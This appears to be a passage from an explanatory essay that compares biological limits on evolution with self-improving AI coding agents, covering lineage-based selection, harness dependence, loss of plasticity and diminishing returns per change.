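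After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. It rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. When the original agent made all the edits instead, progress soon slowed, which suggests that better agents were also better at improving agents.

However, an agent's own score only weakly predicts how good its descendants will be. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, took the measures that two earlier systems used to choose parents and correlated them with the best score each parent's descendants reached. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, so the measures explained at most a fifth of the variation. Similarly, some lineages in Lenski's experiment were fitter than their rivals at generation 500 but had less room to improve, and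 they later died out.

Wang and colleagues therefore chose parents by the average success of their whole lineage, which raised the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.78. To avoid circularity, they left out the branch with the best descendant. These correlations are weighted towards agents with more test results. With equal weights, the advantage on SWE-bench was small (0.51, compared with 0.41 and 0.44 for the older measures). The new system improved an agent from 40 to 56.7 per cent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 per cent, a difference of two tasks. However, the new system needed less than half the computing time.

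Natural selection favours evolvable lineages only under special conditions, such as frequent extinction. An engineer can simply choose them.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improved the edits themselves. Its agents compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task, before deciding what to change. With 24 edits and 200 tests, the system raised an agent's score on a Polyglot subset from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent, compared with 77.9 per cent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. On SWE-bench, both systems started at 68.3 per cent. The Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3 per cent and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 73.3, a difference of three tasks. Liu and colleagues had the budget for few repeat runs, so the larger difference on Polyglot is much stronger evidence than the one on SWE-bench.

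The code that evolved on SWE-bench also worked with a different language model, raising that model's score from 45 to 75 per cent. But all three systems leave the language model unchanged. *Dalek* (2026) cites a finding that evolving a harness does not consistently beat giving the model more computation for each task.

### Which limits carry over

| Biological limit | Condition it needs | Does AI development meet it? |
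|---|---|---|
| Rugged landscapes | Strong, conflicting interactions between parts, and a search that accepts only small improvements | Partly. Parts interact strongly, but developers can keep worse versions and change several parts at once |
| Number of dimensions | Changes that arise without regard to whether they help | Mostly not. Gradients and informed edits favour useful changes |
| Copying errors | Errors that arise faster than selection can remove them | Not when copying files, but harmful edits can escape detection |
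| Entrenchment | Later parts that depend on earlier ones, and no practical way to start again | Partly. Dependence builds up, but developers can go back or rebuild at a cost |

Large neural networks seem to have few poor local minima, but the fitness landscapes of complete agents can be rugged. In one of Xiao and colleagues' experiments, a retrained model solved five more of 51 tasks than the original. With a changed harness, the retrained model solved four fewer than the original. This is sign epistasis, as in the three-gene bacterium. Retraining the model for the new harness put it four tasks ahead of the original.

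An archive helps a search get past such traps by keeping agents that ordinary hill climbing would discard. The best agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents.

The number of dimensions matters less when edits are well informed. Liu and colleagues use a simple model in which each task depends on some of a program's parts. Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts, one of which is faulty. A random guess has a one in ten chance of picking the faulty part. If a second task fails because of the same fault and shares only three parts with the first, the chance rises to one in three. The program's total size doesn't affect these chances, so a larger program is harder to repair only if each task depends on more parts. But the model assumes that each part has one correct setting however the others are set, and the harness experiment shows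 that this isn't always true.

Computers make almost no copying errors, so the closest equivalent in AI is a harmful edit that testing misses. If an agent solves half of 60 tasks, its score has a sampling error of about 6 percentage points. An edit that lowers its true success rate by 1 point will usually go unnoticed, much as slightly harmful mutations can spread by drift when selection is too weak to remove them. The losses from many such edits could add up. Developers can reduce this problem by running more tests, whereas a species cannot choose to have a larger population.

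### Networks that become harder to change

Neural networks can show something like entrenchment even when nobody adds new parts. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported that networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually lost the ability to learn new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early image-recognition task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model's. Regularly resetting a few little-used units prevented the decline.

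*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) also found a loss of plasticity in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, even when the mix of training data stayed the same. Larger models kept their plasticity for longer, so size itself was not the cause. But the delay grew more slowly than model size. If it grew as the square root of size, for example, a model 100 times larger would keep its plasticity only ten times as long, and could still lose it if developers also trained it on 100 times as much data. The trend may not hold for leading systems, which are far larger than the models in this study.

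Longer training can also make a model harder to adapt afterwards. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that after tuning to follow instructions, a billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text) did over 2 per cent worse on several tests than a version trained on 2.3 trillion. They found that longer training made the model's parameters more sensitive to change, so the same adjustment did more damage. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) links the problem to the learning rate, a setting developers can change that controls the size of training steps.

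Xiao and colleagues provide the clearest case of one part depending on another. They took 35 systems with retrained models and replaced each system's harness with the benchmark's reference harness. The average score fell from 19.8 to 2.6 per cent. The same replacement raised the score of a general-purpose model, which had not trained with either harness, from 30.2 to 37.8 per cent. The retrained models had come to depend on the details of their old harnesses, so they performed far worse even with a better one.

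Developers can replace an old design by retraining the model from scratch, which takes hours if the model is small. Retraining the largest models is so expensive that developers may put up with an old design for a long time.

### Gains per change as systems grow

Whether complexity slows AI self-improvement depends on how much each change improves a system as it grows. Nobody appears to have measured this directly. Xiao and colleagues come closest, having recorded the gains from successive versions of each system. The first version typically brought about three quarters of the total gain and was the largest step in 25 of the 28 runs they analysed. In longer runs, the share of later versions that set a new record fell by more than half from the first half to the second.

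Records become rarer even if every attempt is random, since the last of ten random attempts is the best only one time in ten. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the order of the versions within each run. Only versions in the first half set records more often than in the shuffled runs. In the longest run, the only two late improvements came from changing the harness and then retraining the model to suit it.

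These results measure the number of attempts, not the size of the system. The first version often fixed basic faults, such as answers in the wrong format, and later versions had to find subtler problems. Lenski's bacteria also improved more slowly over time without becoming noticeably more complex. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) measures size and finds that programs with more code tended to score higher (correlations of 0.54 on one task and 0.13 on another). But it warns that these correlations don't show that adding code helps, and a high-scoring program may still be hard to improve.

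Theorists have tried to specify when self-improvement would slow down. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that returns must diminish if performance has a ceiling and the set of changes an agent can make stays fixed, but that improvement could accelerate if this set keeps expanding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models two opposing effects, AI's growing contribution to research and the rising difficulty of each advance, neither of which has to dominate permanently. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that gains over a few generations do not imply lasting acceleration, partly because checking each new system may require more resources.

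A direct test would compare agents that score equally well but differ in how much code they have or how strongly its parts interact. Each agent would get the same number of edits. If complexity itself is the obstacle, the more complex agents should gain less per edit. Biologists struggle to find simple and complex organisms that start equally far from their optimum, but engineers could build agents that do.
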